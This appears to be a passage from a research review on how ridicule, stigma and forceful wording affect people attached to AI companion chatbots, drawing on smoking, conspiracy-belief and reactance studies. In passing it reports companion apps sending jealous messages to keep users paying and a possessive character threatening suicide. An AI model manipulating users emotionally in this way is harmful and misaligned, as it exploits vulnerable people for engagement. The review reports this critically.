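Feeling embarrassed is also different from being told off, since relatives can't control how a smoker feels about their disapproval. Smokers whose family and friends disapproved were more likely to set a date for quitting, but they were not clearly more likely to try to quit (odds ratio 1.29, plausible range 0.67 to 2.49).

An ashamed smoker in Australia also knew what to do next, because nearly everyone agrees that smoking is harmful, and could get help from a quitline or nicotine patches. Someone ashamed of loving a chatbot may have no similar help, and may reasonably doubt that they need to stop at all.

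### Ridicule and conspiracy beliefs

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of ridicule by researchers in Hungary. In late 2014, they recruited 813 people from an online panel and played them a four-and-a-half-minute recording in which a speaker claimed that Jews secretly controlled the world, that bankers were exploiting Hungary, and that the European Union was a useless oppressor. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements on these themes. They then heard one of four further recordings, assigned at random, and rated the same statements again.

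One recording used figures and logic to argue against the theory. Another attacked the same logical flaws but made fun of the people who fall for them, mentioning believers in Lizard Men. A third appealed for compassion towards the groups the theory blames, pointing out that early Christians had faced similar accusations. The last was a weather forecast.

Among the 709 people who listened to the end, ridicule slightly lowered agreement with conspiracy beliefs, by 0.11 standard deviations, or about three points on a scale from 8 to 88. Rational argument lowered it by 0.13. Agreement did not change among people who heard the weather forecast, and the shift in the compassion group was small enough to be due to chance.

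The evidence for ridicule is a little weaker when the groups' final scores are compared directly. In that comparison, rational argument clearly beat the weather forecast, but ridicule narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Ridicule probably did have an effect, since changes within each person are a more sensitive measure, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to a plain argument. The mocking speaker also gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the mockery added anything.

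Orosz and colleagues measured participants' stated beliefs a few minutes after they heard a speech. The researchers did not follow up the next day or measure behavior. The participants were ordinary internet users whose average agreement was close to the middle of the scale. The speaker was laughing at other people, and a listener sitting alone at a computer could quietly decide not to be one of them without losing anything. A companion user who changes their mind after being mocked may have to give up the relationship they value most.

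Orosz and colleagues give much the same explanation for the effect of ridicule, which they think widens the distance between the listener and a group the listener doesn't want to join. They illustrate this with the Ku Klux Klan, whose recruitment supposedly collapsed in the 1940s after the writer Stetson Kennedy exposed its rituals as ludicrous. They give no source for the story, and even if it is true, it concerns people who had not yet joined.

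The speaker in the compassion recording asked for sympathy with Jews and the other targets of the theory, but offered none to the people who believed it. The recording's failure therefore doesn't show that kindness toward believers fails. An experiment closer to a family's situation would have had someone treat the believers warmly.

### Weak and strong identification

How people respond to shame may depend on how much the habit is part of who they are. Someone who sees smoking as just something they do can escape the shame by quitting, but someone who thinks of themselves as a smoker would have to give up part of their identity, and may find it easier to dismiss the critic.

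Helweg-Larsen, Pyakuryal and Pisinger (2020), in *Reminders of a Stigmatized Status Might Help Smokers Quit*, tested whether reminders of stigma affected the intention to quit among 111 American and 111 Danish smokers. Some read a newspaper article explaining that people find smoking disgusting and that it damages smokers' love lives and job prospects. The others read about the stigma of eczema. The smoking article strengthened the intention to quit among people who identified only weakly as smokers, but had no effect on the others.

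This could explain why the evidence conflicts. Norms against smoking would work on the many smokers who are already half-detached from the habit, but fail with the committed ones. An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Does It Help Smokers If We Stigmatize Them?*, Helweg-Larsen, Sorgen and Pisinger had 224 heavy smokers give a speech while smoking, some on video and some on audio only. Among smokers who identified strongly with smoking, those whose smoking was visible became less interested in quitting than those whose smoking was hidden, and were readier to believe that the risks didn't apply to them.

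But the pattern did not hold up in a second experiment reported alongside the newspaper one. In it, 194 American smokers recalled a time when someone had mistreated them, either for smoking or because of their age. *The effect of identity-related interventions on physical activity- and smoking-related identities* (van Vliet, Penfornis and colleagues, 2026) reports that remembering mistreatment over smoking did not change intentions to quit overall. Those who felt threatened by the memory became more interested in tools for quitting, whether they identified strongly or weakly as smokers.

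The follow-up had people remember an old insult instead of reading a new one, and people who have lived with an insult for years may already have accepted it. Van Vliet and colleagues rated the quality of the newspaper experiment at 40% and that of the follow-up at 20%, partly because the reports left out details needed to judge them. The idea that identity decides the outcome is plausible, but it rests on a couple of experiments from one research group, and none of them measured whether anybody quit.

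Another possibility is that shame helps least when people already feel a lot of it. That would fit the American outreach programme, which failed with smokers who perceived more stigma, and an experiment in South Korea, where people judge women who smoke much more harshly than men who smoke.

### Disapproving of a product, a behaviour or a person

In *Resistance to anti-smoking messages*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed government anti-smoking videos to 60 women and 60 men aged 19 to 35. A random half of each sex saw clips about physical harm. The other half saw clips in which smokers get cold looks or are made to feel ashamed.

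| Group | Videos | Intention to quit before | Intention to quit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Physical harm | 8.03 | 10.23 |
| Women | Shame | 6.63 | 6.47 |
| Men | Physical harm | 8.03 | 8.87 |
| Men | Shame | 7.63 | 8.60 |

Men responded to shame about as well as to health warnings, while women responded strongly to the warnings but not to shame. The women's small drop after the shaming clips could easily be chance, so this is evidence that shame failed with them, not that it backfired. Each group had only 30 people, the women who saw the shaming clips started with weaker intentions, and the researchers measured everything in a single session. Even so, the result suggests that disapproval of someone's behavior can work when disapproval of the person does not.

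People can disapprove of a chatbot product, a user's behaviour or the user. "That app sends jealous messages to keep you paying" is about the product. "You were up until three and missed your shift" is about behaviour. "Only a loser would date a chatbot" is about the person, and only this kind of disapproval is necessarily stigmatising.

Listeners don't always distinguish criticism of a behaviour from criticism of the person. Ploug and colleagues accept that a campaign can make a behaviour less acceptable without stigmatising anyone, but they think stigma is likely to follow in practice. Someone who hears that talking to a chatbot at night is sad may reasonably infer that the speaker finds them sad. A remark about behaviour is safer when it mentions a consequence the person already minds, such as a missed shift.

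Criticising a companion chatbot is more complicated than criticising cigarettes because users, unlike smokers, may feel protective of the product. They may hear "that thing is just a scam" as an insult to someone they love. Users can more easily separate the companion from the company, as Chen and Hiniker's participants did, so they may even welcome a complaint about a clumsy update.

Shaming people for their own good is also morally questionable. Ploug and colleagues argue that deliberately stigmatising people to improve public health is almost always wrong, because it degrades them, exposes them to harm they have not agreed to, and nobody can be confident that it does more good than harm. They were writing about public policy and infectious disease, but their argument applies more strongly to chatbots than to smoking, because attachment to a chatbot may be harmless.

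### What ridicule of chatbot attachment would probably do

These predictions extrapolate from evidence on smoking, eating and conspiracy beliefs, so none deserves high confidence. "Moderate" means more likely than not, and "low" means little better than a guess.

| Who hears the ridicule | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Onlookers who don't use chatbots for company | They become slightly less willing to say they would try it | Moderate |
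| Onlookers | They are less likely to become companion users over the following year | Low |
| Light users | Some cut back or stop | Low to moderate |
| Light users | Others carry on and stop mentioning it | Moderate |
| Deeply attached users | They become more secretive | Moderate, and the firmest of these |
| Deeply attached users | They see less of the people who mock them | Moderate |
| Deeply attached users | They rely more on the chatbot | Low to moderate |
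| Deeply attached users | They feel closer to other companion users | Low to moderate; higher if the mockery comes from people in power |

Onlookers are in much the same position as the Hungarian listeners. They lose nothing by distancing themselves from people who love chatbots, so ridicule should change what they say. It is less clear whether ridicule would change what they do when they are lonely, especially since many people drift into these relationships without deciding to start one.

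Light users resemble the smokers who barely thought of themselves as smokers. Ridicule could persuade some of them to stop, which is the best argument for it. But a light user can also keep using the app without telling anyone. If they later become dependent on it, their family will find out late.

The safest prediction is that deeply attached users who are shamed will hide their chatbot use, since this requires only the first step of the loop and hiding a chatbot is easy. Increased reliance is less certain because it requires every step, and the evidence that distress drives people back to a habit is mixed. Reactance may add to the effect when the mockery comes with an order to stop. Some attached users will probably quit out of embarrassment, as some smokers do, and may be glad afterwards, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

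Someone who jokes in public can't choose which of these groups hears the joke. A colleague who laughs about AI girlfriends over lunch may discourage one listener from trying an app and teach another, who already has one, never to mention it.

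## Learning from what companion users say about mockery and secrecy

Evidence from smokers and dieters can only suggest how people who love chatbots will react to ridicule. Several research teams have interviewed companion users about how others treat them. The interviews support the prediction that deeply attached users become secretive, but they offer much less evidence about whether shame makes anyone rely more on the chatbot.

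### Keeping the relationship secret

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Fear of judgement came up often in the interviews. One parent told their adult children about using AI for business but left out the romance, because "for me it isn't a problem, but for them, it might be." Anticipated stigma was enough for the parent to keep the relationship secret, though they were guessing how the children would react.

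Other people became secretive after a bad experience. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) interviewed 20 long-term users recruited from Reddit. One posted a screenshot of a chat with their companion and deleted it within two hours because strangers were calling them psychotic. This person also reported death and rape threats. Another interviewee, a therapist, said their own support group had called them "double-crazy".

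Kinder reactions can hurt as well. One of the 20 felt uncomfortable when people assumed they had "a certain pathology" and needed rescuing. A worried relative may give that impression without ever mocking anyone.

Some users would hide their companions even if technology made them easy to show to others. In *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026), 17 users kept a photo diary for three weeks and imagined seeing their companions beside them through special glasses. Eleven wanted nobody else to see the companion in formal or sensitive places such as offices, though some were more concerned about confidentiality than embarrassment. One was happy to have the companion anywhere but said of the public, "I don't want to be a target." Another disliked telling people she talked to AI at all and expected anyone who saw her companion to think she had no friends.

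Users often hide their companion use from some people but not others. The autistic man whose family sends him to his companion app during meltdowns told Chen and Hiniker that he lies to his friends about using it. "I hate living a lie," he said. Many of those friends are artists who strongly oppose AI, so they might object just as much if he used AI to write emails.

Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, though, met with full understanding, and only one of those with a human partner had hidden the AI relationship from that partner. One interviewee's wife liked how happy the companion made them. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) found no evidence of stigma in its interviews, and its participants posted enthusiastically about their AI romances on social media. But people who already post about a relationship are probably not the ones most afraid of discovery.

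Secrecy may be more common among young couples. According to Leodex's *Study*, a news summary of a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 in relationships, half of those who regularly used AI companions hid at least some of that use from their partner. Nearly 30% said their partner knew nothing about it. These figures are a poor measure of stigma, because someone who hides an AI companion from their partner may fear being accused of cheating more than being ridiculed.

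### Moving out of public view

Companion users can also hide as a group. As public interest in them grew, Lee and colleagues' interviewees came to prefer private or invite-only forums because they expected more harassment on public sites such as Reddit. The move probably protects them from trolls, but it also keeps clinicians from reaching them with sensible warnings and may make it harder for lonely newcomers to join.

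There is less evidence that ridicule makes people see less of their friends and relatives. Yuan and colleagues analysed Reddit posts and interviewed 18 users, and concluded that users who grow closer to a chatbot may face stigma, "leading to curtailed outreach". One interviewee said most people they had tried to introduce to chatbots reacted negatively. That is evidence of disapproval, but it doesn't show that the interviewee then avoided anyone.

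Yuan and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot takes so little effort that human company starts to feel demanding by comparison. This could happen even to someone whose friends were entirely supportive. The Reddit analysis did not measure stigma, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Other people had stopped confiding in friends because they were afraid of being a burden. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who took her medication more reliably with her companion's encouragement had hidden her low moods because her friends preferred her cheerful. Another woman worried that she bored her family and friends with her problems. Both needed to hear that they were welcome to talk about their problems, and a promise not to laugh at the chatbot would not have helped either of them much.

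### Shame, quitting and going back

The account of the man who lied to his artist friends comes closest to showing how shame can lead back to reliance. He stopped using the app because he felt ashamed, but he had nothing to replace it. He became lonely and went back "because then I do have a boyfriend."

His return doesn't prove that shame deepened his reliance. Other people in the same study went back without mentioning shame. One woman left because she doubted that her companion's affection was authentic, but she couldn't stay away for more than a few days. Loneliness after a breakup may be enough to bring people back, whatever made them leave.

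Another participant's story gives more support to those who favour ridicule. She discovered Character.AI through a funny TikTok video, and later watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support and read comments saying they do it because nobody loves them. She felt ashamed and began to question whether what she was doing was okay.

Her relationship eventually ended, and the mockery may have helped, but she also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to the videos. She was the student who had been skipping classes, and her companion was the possessive character that threatened to kill itself. The videos also mocked strangers, so she could consider the criticism in private, like the Hungarian listeners.

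People can also keep feeling guilty without giving up the habit. The woman who called her relationship an addiction said, "I know it's bad. I feel a lot of guilt," and was still trying to break away. A man who had lost interest in his companion after his exams still wished he had never needed it. His regret came too late to change his behaviour and may only make him less willing to talk about it.

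Eom and colleagues argue that stigma reinforces dependence by keeping people from talking openly about their chatbot use, which could help them judge it. This is plausible, since someone who can't mention a chatbot can't ask a friend whether its advice sounds sensible. But the researchers interviewed people during a single month and did not measure whether dependence rose after a bad reaction. Some participants also kept a critical distance without outside help. One man regularly reminded himself that he was addressing a language model and made sure he could stop using it.

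Other people's opinions may not matter much to people who stay with their companions. When Lee and colleagues asked survey respondents what influenced their relationships, social circles came last, behind the respondents themselves, the companion, the AI company and online communities. Reactions to model updates and ways of coping with them made up a third of the Reddit discussion. However, people who quit because of ridicule would probably not have been on a companion forum to answer the survey.

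The interviews don't strengthen the prediction that ridicule increases reliance, because they include one man who nearly fits it and one woman who may have benefited from criticism.

### Group pride and outside perspective

On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, many members respond to stigma with pride. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe members defending AI relationships and reassuring one another that theirs are legitimate. Some wear wedding rings. One announced her engagement to a chatbot named Kasper, which had "chosen" the ring from photos she sent.

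Hostile outsiders seem to energise the forum. Lee and colleagues used software to score the emotional tone of posts and found that those about outsiders were more negative than the rest, but also more excited and assertive. Despite the trolling, the forum grew from 27,000 members in 2025 to over 75,000 by the time of their study, although press coverage or the spread of chatbots could explain the growth.

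This fits the theory that rejection strengthens identification with a group. But neither study followed individual members, so neither can show that anyone joined ashamed and later became proud. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also looked only at top-ranked posts, and defiant posts probably get more votes than doubtful ones.

Belonging to such a group may do some good. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They argue that a chatbot tends to intensify the user's existing emotional state, which may make a hopeful person more hopeful or a despairing one more despairing. Fellow users, who are outside that exchange, could offer another perspective, and they seemed to help protect members from stigma.

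A relative therefore shouldn't treat membership of a companion forum as a bad sign in itself. It may be the only place where the person discusses the chatbot with other people. The relative can look at how members respond when someone says their use is getting out of hand. The forum may be helping if members encourage that person to sleep and see friends, but it may be making the chatbot harder to leave if they treat every doubt as a betrayal.

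Companion users also ridicule one another. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that people who raise the idea of AI consciousness on Reddit are told "you're mentally ill, go touch grass". The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because it "tends to derail what the community is about". The ban stops members from encouraging each other's beliefs about conscious machines, but also from gently questioning them. Someone who is becoming delusional might leave for a smaller group where everybody agrees.

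### Why fear of judgement may add to a chatbot's appeal

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) helps explain why someone might prefer to confide in a chatbot. Its six experiments, with a total of 3,341 employed American adults, examined how people respond to support from AI or from a human after a minor unpleasant experience, such as a rude remark.

In a pilot survey, 199 other people expected humans to be much more capable than AI of judging others negatively (6.2 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale). They also expected humans to be far more capable of empathy (6.4 against 2.7).

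In the first two studies, participants imagined arriving half an hour late for work at a university bookshop because of a traffic jam, then heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They wrote a message about what had happened and listened to a supportive reply. Everyone heard the same reply, but some believed it came from AI and others from a person.

In the later studies, participants described a real unpleasant encounter from their own lives and received a live response.

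| Study | Participants | Source of support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | The same recording, attributed to AI or a coworker | Less fear of judgement with AI (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale); less anxiety, stress and negative mood |
| 2 | 1,099 | The same recording, attributed to AI, a coworker or a hotline worker | Less fear with AI (2.80 against 3.21 for the coworker and 3.12 for the hotline worker); participants again felt better |
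| 3 | 448 | A real chatbot or a real person, one reply each | Less fear with AI (1.39 against 1.74); no direct difference in anxiety, stress or mood |
| 4 | 499 | The same chatbot, presented as AI or as a hotline worker | AI exceeded expectations of empathy by more (72 against 65, where 50 means "as expected") |
| 5 | 294 | As in study 4 | AI again did better against expectations (59 against 50); participants rated its support as more effective |
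| 6 | 401 | A real chatbot or a real person, in a longer exchange | No direct difference in how effective the support seemed |

Participants consistently feared judgement less when they thought they were dealing with AI. In the first two studies the words were identical, so the difference must come from whether participants believed the source was AI or human. They feared judgement from a stranger on a hotline about as much as from a coworker, which suggests that they were not just worried about office gossip.

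The evidence that AI made people feel better is more mixed. In the two imaginary scenes, AI made people feel better by roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. But in studies 3 and 6, where real people gave the support, the human and AI groups ended up feeling about the same. The human helpers may have made up for the extra fear in some other way, even though those in study 3 were ordinary participants who could send only one message.

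Raveendhran and Foulk did find an indirect benefit in study 3. People who talked to AI feared judgement less, and people who feared judgement less tended to feel better. The researchers had predicted this pattern. However, they randomly assigned the source of support, not the amount of fear, so people who felt better for some other reason may also have worried less about judgement.

Less fear also did not visibly make people more open. In the four studies with live exchanges, participants used about as many words expressing anger, anxiety and sadness with AI as with a real or supposed human. In study 5, however, they said they felt freer to express negative emotions to AI.

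These results suggest that being judged by other people makes chatbots more appealing. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said she told a chatbot about past hurts because it wouldn't judge her: "You don't worry that it might think badly of you." If her friends had mocked her for using it, confiding in them would have become riskier, but confiding in the chatbot would not.

The experiments don't show that this happens to deeply attached people. The participants were getting over slights such as being cut off in traffic, and they had one short exchange with a helper they had no relationship with. Raveendhran and Foulk measured participants' feelings right afterwards and did not track whether anyone went back to the chatbot. They warn against applying the results to serious problems or long-term support.

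The experiments also concern a different fear, since participants worried about what a helper would think of them after a bad encounter, while a companion user may worry about what people think of the companion. Participants' fear was also weak in the live exchange of study 3, where even the human group's average was close to "not at all".

Experience might also change what people expect. Someone whose companion sulks or sends jealous messages may start to worry about its reactions too. Raveendhran and Foulk point out that people may fear human judgement less after repeated good experiences with human supporters. A sister who listens calmly several times might reduce the chatbot's advantage, though nobody has yet tested this with companion users.

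### How observers judge people who use AI

Companion users' fear of judgement has some basis in fact. Raveendhran and Foulk cite work by Dang and Liu (2024), who found that people see those who seek advice from AI as less fully human, and especially as less capable of emotion. People may well see those who love a chatbot the same way.

*Understanding AI Stigma* (Goh, Yap and Hartanto, 2026) presents a 12-item questionnaire measuring stigma towards AI users, developed through five studies with 1,426 people in the United States and Singapore. Scores were related to technophobia and anxiety about AI. Some contempt for companion users may therefore reflect general unease about the technology, as it may have among the artist friends.

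Both studies are about AI users in general, not companion users specifically. For a direct test, researchers could describe the same lonely person to different observers, varying only whether the person spends evenings with a chatbot, a pen pal or a dog. The observers would rate the person's sanity and warmth, and say whether they would invite the person to dinner. No such experiment seems to have appeared yet.

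### Why the interviews can't settle the matter

The interview studies each involved 13 to 30 people, and most recruited at least partly from online communities. They may understate how often shame gets people to quit, because those who quit after ridicule have little reason to stay on a companion forum. They may also understate how much harm shame does, because they leave out people too ashamed to speak to a researcher.

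Participants also had to remember and explain their own behaviour. Someone who has drifted away from friends may blame the friends' disapproval because that is easier to describe than months of preferring the chatbot. Eom and colleagues deliberately treated participants' accounts of their lives as authoritative, which is a reasonable way to study how stigma feels but can't establish its effects.

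A better study would measure stigma first and chatbot use later in the same people. Researchers could ask companion users how they expect others to react, record their chatbot use and contact with friends, and repeat the survey a few months later. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers would also need to account for earlier loneliness, because lonely people might both expect more contempt and use chatbots more.

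An experiment would give a clearer answer, but none appears to have exposed attached users to ridicule and then tracked their use. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read a mocking news story about companion users, a sympathetic one, or a story on an unrelated subject. With the volunteers' permission, they could compare how long each group used the chatbot over the following week and how often they contacted friends. The mocking story would have to be mild, because some volunteers might have nobody but the chatbot to turn to after reading it.

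## Wording advice so that it does not provoke resistance

Well-meant advice can backfire, just as ridicule can. Suppose a woman tells her brother that he has to give up his AI companion before it ruins his life. He may agree that he chats too much and still resent the order. If he then opens the app partly to prove that he can, he is showing reactance.

Psychologists have studied for decades which words provoke resistance. Most of their experiments tested health messages from strangers, on subjects like sugar and alcohol, so the results are only a rough guide to talking with a brother or sister about a chatbot.

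### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. In *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide reactance into four parts, each leading to the next.

Resistance starts with a freedom, which is anything people believe they can choose to do. They must know that they have the freedom and feel able to use it, so people don't resent losing a choice they never thought they had. For example, a brother who is attached to a chatbot companion may believe he can talk to it whenever he likes.

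The next step is a threat to the freedom, meaning anything that makes it harder to use. His sister could end the freedom altogether by taking his phone, but advice alone can threaten it. Even a favour can threaten it if it puts someone under pressure to return the favour.

A threat to someone's freedom produces reactance, an urge to get that freedom back. The urge is stronger when the freedom is important, when the threat is severe, and when the speaker is plainly trying to persuade.

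Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which college students below the legal drinking age drank more after the limit rose from 18 to 21. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, lists less direct ways. People may come to like the forbidden thing more, seek out others who do it, think less of whoever gave the advice, or deny that there is a problem.

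Some of these responses would push a companion user further into the attachment. The brother might chat with the bot more, or decide that his sister is a busybody and stop calling her. He might also only be annoyed for an evening.

People who try and fail to restore a freedom may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, which an onlooker can mistake for agreement.

### Measuring it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so for years researchers tended to assume it was the cause whenever a message failed, even though messages fail for many reasons. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to measure it, with two experiments on flossing and student drinking. According to Reynolds-Tylus, they compared four possibilities and found that the best fit was to treat reactance as anger and arguing back in one's head, so entangled that they form a single reaction.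 The other three possibilities were anger alone, arguing back alone, and both as separate reactions.

Researchers now usually ask about the threat first, then about anger and negative thoughts. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) had people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement about threat was "The message tried to make a decision for me", and one about anger was "This message makes me feel irritated." For negative thoughts, people rated whether their thoughts during the video were mostly unfavourable.

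The separate questions about threat matter because a message can annoy people for unrelated reasons, such as bad grammar. Similarly, the sister can't easily tell whether her brother is angry because she gave him an order or because she did it in front of his friends.

### How much the wording matters on average

Forceful wording provokes reactance, but the average effect is modest. Reynolds-Tylus describes a 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains that pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants. It supported Dillard and Shen's model and linked forceful language to more reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between the two. Roughly, this means a person who reads a forceful message will be more reactant than a person who reads a mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

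People who reacted more strongly were also less persuaded, with correlations of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the link between forceful wording and these reactions by the link between the reactions and persuasion suggests that forceful wording reduces persuasion only slightly by provoking them, with a correlation of about −0.04. Even this may overstate the effect, because people who already disagree with a message are likely to be both angrier and harder to persuade.

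The pooled correlations link forceful language to weaker persuasion, but they don't show that it makes people do the opposite of what a message asks. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's news release about Li and Shi's work, therefore goes further than the evidence supports when it describes forceful language as "driving audiences to do the exact opposite."

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and found that results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) found that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. A relative therefore can't assume that softening more words will make their advice better received.

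According to Hong Kong Baptist University, Li and Shi found that resistance was stronger when messages concerned repeated habits, and stronger for text alone than for richer formats such as video. Talking to a chatbot companion every night is one such habit. The format finding may be a reason to raise the subject in person rather than by text message, although the studies did not compare those two. It also matters for written notices, such as reminders that a chatbot is not human.

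### When wording mattered and when it didn't

Any attempt to persuade seems to provoke a little resistance. Hachaturyan and colleagues randomly assigned 4,013 adults in the United Kingdom to watch one of five short animations. Three told the same story about a mother and daughter and the dangers of sugar, narrated by the daughter, the mother or the family doctor. Another gave advice on sunscreen, and the last explained earthquakes. Average reactance was 1.56 out of 5 after the earthquake video, 1.76 after the sunscreen video and 1.99 after the sugar videos. Viewers of the sugar videos still mostly agreed with the advice, rating it about 4.2 out of 5.

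Patronising language did surprisingly little harm in a Dutch experiment. In *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* (van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues, 2022), 1,947 adults read about sugary drinks. Some read plain facts, some read the same facts with prominent references to official bodies, and some got those references plus patronising wording (the paper's example is "Everyone should know this").

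The patronising version slightly increased readers' feeling that their freedom was under threat, by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. It had no clear harmful effect on the other six outcomes, which included anger and negative thoughts, attitudes to cutting down, and intentions. Readers of both official versions thought better of the source. But patronising wording increased reactance by 0.22 points among people with a higher education.

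Van Meurs and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more reactance because they relied heavily on students. Their own participants came from a random sample of the Dutch population and were 57 years old on average. A warning about cola is less personal than a warning about someone you love, so the study's null result may not extend to deeply attached users.

In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, Miller, McGregor and colleagues (2021) tested wording that newspapers might use. They showed 1,350 people in Scotland and England an article about a new law that would treat adults as organ donors unless they opted out. One version told people who did not want to donate that they "must now opt-out", and another told them that they could always choose to. The article also mentioned either the 400 people who had died waiting for a transplant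 in the past year or the 4,990 who had received one.

Articles that said "must" slightly lowered people's intention to donate when they described the deaths (from 6.25 to 6.14 on a seven-point scale) and slightly raised it when they described the successful transplants (from 6.23 to 6.34). The milder articles did not change people's intention. The forceful wording made people feel more threatened (2.26 against 2.09) but not angrier.

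Anger differed far more with people's existing opinions than with the wording. After reading the article, people who planned to opt out scored 3.45 for anger, compared with 1.74 for those who planned to opt in. Only 49 people planned to opt out, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign opinions. Even a well-worded message from a sister will probably cause some anger if her brother doesn't want to change.

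Pictures can also provoke reactance. In *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025), 240 Swiss adults looked at posters urging them to use public transport instead of cars. They felt more threatened by a man photographed from below than by the same man at eye level (2.61 against 2.36 on a five-point scale), and more threatened by an angry face than by a happy one (2.62 against 2.07). The biggest difference was between posters that showed a good choice beside a bad one and posters that showed only the good choice (2.58 against 1.81).

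Everyone in that experiment saw both versions of each poster, so some may have guessed its purpose. But a second experiment, in which each person saw only one version of each feature, also linked all three features to more threat. A father who stands over his daughter's chair looking furious will probably provoke more resistance than one who sits down beside her and says the same words, though this has not been tested.

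### Choosing the words

The best-supported change is to replace "must" with "could". Most of the studies that Ma and colleagues pooled compared commands using "must" or "have to" with milder suggestions. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which adolescents were less inclined to smoke after seeing an anti-tobacco message with implied advice than after seeing one with explicit advice.

But mild wording can be unclear. Miller and colleagues suspect this is why their gentler articles had no effect. "You could maybe think about your evenings a bit" won't offend many people, but few would know what to do.

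Telling people what they must not do seems to provoke more resistance than telling them what they must do. In *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, Niesta Kayser, Graupmann and colleagues (2016) had students count letters on a screen using a method of their choice, then made them switch. They told some students that they must choose a different method and others that they must not choose the same one. The two instructions amount to the same thing, but the second provoked more reactance and led to worse performance, though the analysis included only 53 students. In a second experiment, about a change to a degree programme, resistance was strongest when the message combined a restriction with negative wording. "Come and eat with us" is therefore probably safer than "Don't sit in your room with that app."

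Another method is to tell the person that they may refuse. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request made people more likely to agree and less reactant. But people can grant a simple request on the spot, whereas giving up a companion may take months.

Evidence on ending a message with a line such as "The choice is yours" is mixed. Such a line made an exercise message feel less threatening to students. In an experiment on recycling, it helped after a forceful message but not after a mild one. It also failed in radio advertisements for organ donation, perhaps because it was under ten words, while the more successful versions ran to over fifty. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that these endings can backfire after mild wording. Someone who has only made a suggestion may sound grudging if they add that the listener is free to ignore it.

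Giving people a real choice may work better than telling them they have one. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which students felt less threatened by advice to either use sunscreen or wear protective clothing than by advice with only one option. The difference was greater when the wording was forceful.

Giving reasons also seems to help. *Don't touch that dial* describes an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings. People who got a clear justification for the changes were less angry than those who did not (1.49 against 1.77) and had fewer negative thoughts (2.44 against 2.83). Mentioning the effects on other people may also help. In a study of diabetes education, messages about how a patient's choices affected family and friends provoked less reactance than messages about the patient alone. That is just one study, and a remark like "Think what you're doing to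 your mother" could easily have the opposite effect.

A story can hide an attempt to persuade. In one experiment, students watched either a television drama or a factual programme about teenage pregnancy. The drama seemed less like an attempt to persuade, and students who saw less persuasion felt less reactance. But the sugar videos were also stories, and they still provoked some reactance. Hachaturyan and colleagues wonder whether viewers felt manipulated when the girl's father dies of complications from diabetes. A relative who makes up a story about "a friend who got too close to a chatbot" risks making the listener feel manipulated too.

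It is less clear whether the speaker matters. In theory, listeners should feel more threatened by experts and people with power, and less by people similar to themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of wildlife policy that supports this. But in the sugar trial, average reactance was nearly the same whether the narrator was the child (1.99), the mother (2.03) or the doctor (1.95), even though viewers considered the doctor the most qualified. Those narrators were cartoon characters with no power over the viewers. A parent who pays the phone bill does have power, and a teenager may hear that parent's suggestion as an order.

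### Who is more likely to resist

Younger people tend to show more reactance than older people, according to Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. This matters because young adults are also more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Petrova adds that reactance may undermine persuasion more among men than women, though the evidence is tentative.

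Some people of any age dislike being told what to do. Researchers identify them with questionnaire statements such as "Advice and recommendations usually induce me to do just the opposite." Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory provoked more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people who scored high on this trait. Other researchers doubt that the questionnaires measure a stable trait.

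A gentle approach seems to suit people who resist being told what to do. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) combined 13 controlled studies of therapy with 1,208 patients. It found a large benefit (0.79 standard deviations) from giving the more resistant patients a less directive therapist. But therapy patients have come for help, which many companion users have no reason to do, so the finding may not apply to them.

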